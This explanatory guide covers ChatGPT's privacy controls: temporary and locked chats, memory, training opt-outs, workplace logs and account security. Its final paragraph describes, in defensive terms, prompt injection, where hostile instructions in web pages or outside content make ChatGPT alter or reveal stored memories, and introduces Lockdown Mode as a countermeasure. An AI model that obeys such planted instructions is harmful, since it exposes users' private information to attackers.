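In 2024 OpenAI recommended temporary chats for conversations without memory. On 27 August 2026 it began letting users choose whether a temporary chat could use their memories, custom instructions and plugins. Temporary chats are still unpersonalised by default, and users can't change their choice after the conversation starts.

The same update lets users save a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that saving turns it into a regular chat, even if it began without personalisation. The chat then follows the account's normal settings, so ChatGPT may use it to personalise later replies and OpenAI may use it for training. Someone who asks about seizures in a temporary chat and saves it to keep one useful paragraph also gives ChatGPT access to the rest. Copying the paragraph into a separate document avoids this.

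A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose. If a temporary chat uses one, the GPT may send data to another company. That company's privacy policy then applies to the data, and the company may keep it for longer than 30 days.

### Locked chats

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI began to introduce locked chats. These stay in the account but don't appear in the regular history, among pinned chats or in conversation search. Users open them with a four-digit PIN or, on supported phones, with a face scan, a fingerprint or the phone's own lock. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* recommends them for people who share a screen or a device.

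A locked chat can use relevant information from regular memory, but messages the user sends while it is locked don't personalise regular chats. ChatGPT may remember those messages for use in other locked chats. Locking the March conversation in December would hide it from someone glancing at the sidebar, but ChatGPT could still remember the diagnosis. To keep a new subject out of regular memory, the user needs to lock the chat before mentioning it. If they later unlock the chat permanently, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for regular memory.

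Locking also doesn't encrypt the chat end to end, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI from reading the chat, and it doesn't change the company's retention or training rules. Tronco (2026) notes in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that anyone with an existing shared link can still read the shared part of the conversation, and that files already in Space stay visible there.

Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes every locked chat, along with memories that exist only in those chats, and OpenAI can't recover them. Locked chats are therefore a poor place to keep the only copy of anything important. The deletion also prevents someone who gets into the account from reading the locked chats by resetting the PIN.

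### The safety exception

None of these settings completely prevents ChatGPT from using earlier conversations. OpenAI says that turning off memory or personalisation doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". The exception also applies to temporary chats.

OpenAI's purpose is to help ChatGPT respond more safely, which might matter for someone who described a crisis in an earlier chat. The memory help page doesn't list which situations count as high-risk, and the memory settings have no switch for this use. Users can turn off personalisation, but they can't make ChatGPT treat every conversation as entirely separate.

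### Training and advertising

OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. The setting that controls this, "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls, is on by default. Turning it off doesn't delete chats or affect memory, so a user can opt out of training and keep past-chat search.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes exceptions to the training opt-out. If a user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A subscriber who has opted out but rates one answer about epilepsy medication could therefore make the rest of that chat available for training. OpenAI may also use conversations from Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has opted out. A separate setting controls the sharing of voice data for training.

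Deleting a chat removes the stored text but doesn't undo any training that has already used it. People who want to keep a subject out of training need to change the training setting before discussing it or use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use for training unless the user saves it.

Some users also object to how OpenAI handles chats outside training. In September 2026, two of them filed a proposed class action. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their allegation that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation remains unproven.

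OpenAI began showing ads to Free and Go users in February 2026. Ad personalisation has separate controls, so turning off memory or opting out of training may not stop it.

On a teenager's linked account, a parent can manage the memory settings and whether conversations are used for training. According to OpenAI, the training setting is on by default for these accounts too.

### Chats on a work or school account

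By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare accounts. On these accounts, the organisation sets many of the rules, including how long it keeps chats and which memory features people can use. Employees who want to export their data or delete their account usually have to ask the organisation.

Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces can't reset a user's PIN or unlock a chat, but they may not need to, because locked chats still appear in the conversation logs that OpenAI makes available to organisations for compliance. Eligible Enterprise customers can also obtain temporary chats for 30 days, even if they have chosen a different retention period for other chats. If an employee discusses epilepsy in a locked or temporary chat at work, their employer may still be able to read it, even if it is hidden from a colleague looking at the screen.

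Healthcare organisations' contracts with OpenAI for handling patients' protected health information don't cover the improved memory that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. OpenAI turns the feature off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells staff not to enter such information when using it.

### Access to the account

Anyone who can sign in to an account can read its regular chats, open the memory summary and ask ChatGPT what it remembers. Past-chat search lets an intruder find sensitive information more easily, by asking "What health problems have I mentioned?" instead of looking through years of chat titles.

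Since 25 September 2026, users on the web have been able to see a security history of recent sign-ins, sign-outs and changes to settings such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Entries include times, locations and devices, though some details may be approximate. OpenAI has also announced optional stronger protection in *Advanced Account Security*.

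On 30 October OpenAI began letting users of its mobile apps stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own chats and memory. Two people who share a phone can use this to keep their histories out of each other's replies, but anyone holding the unlocked phone can switch between the accounts.

OpenAI introduced the Privacy Center on 21 September. It explains memory, data use, connected apps and account security in one place, and links to the relevant controls, which are still in ChatGPT's settings.

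An attacker may be able to make ChatGPT alter or reveal what it remembers without signing in, by putting hostile instructions in a web page or other outside content. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced two defences, Lockdown Mode and warning labels for features with elevated risk. Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services, which reduces the ways such instructions can send private data out. OpenAI first offered it to organisations, but OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* now lists eligible personal accounts too. The mode is optional and disables or limits some useful features, so it makes most sense for people with sensitive histories.
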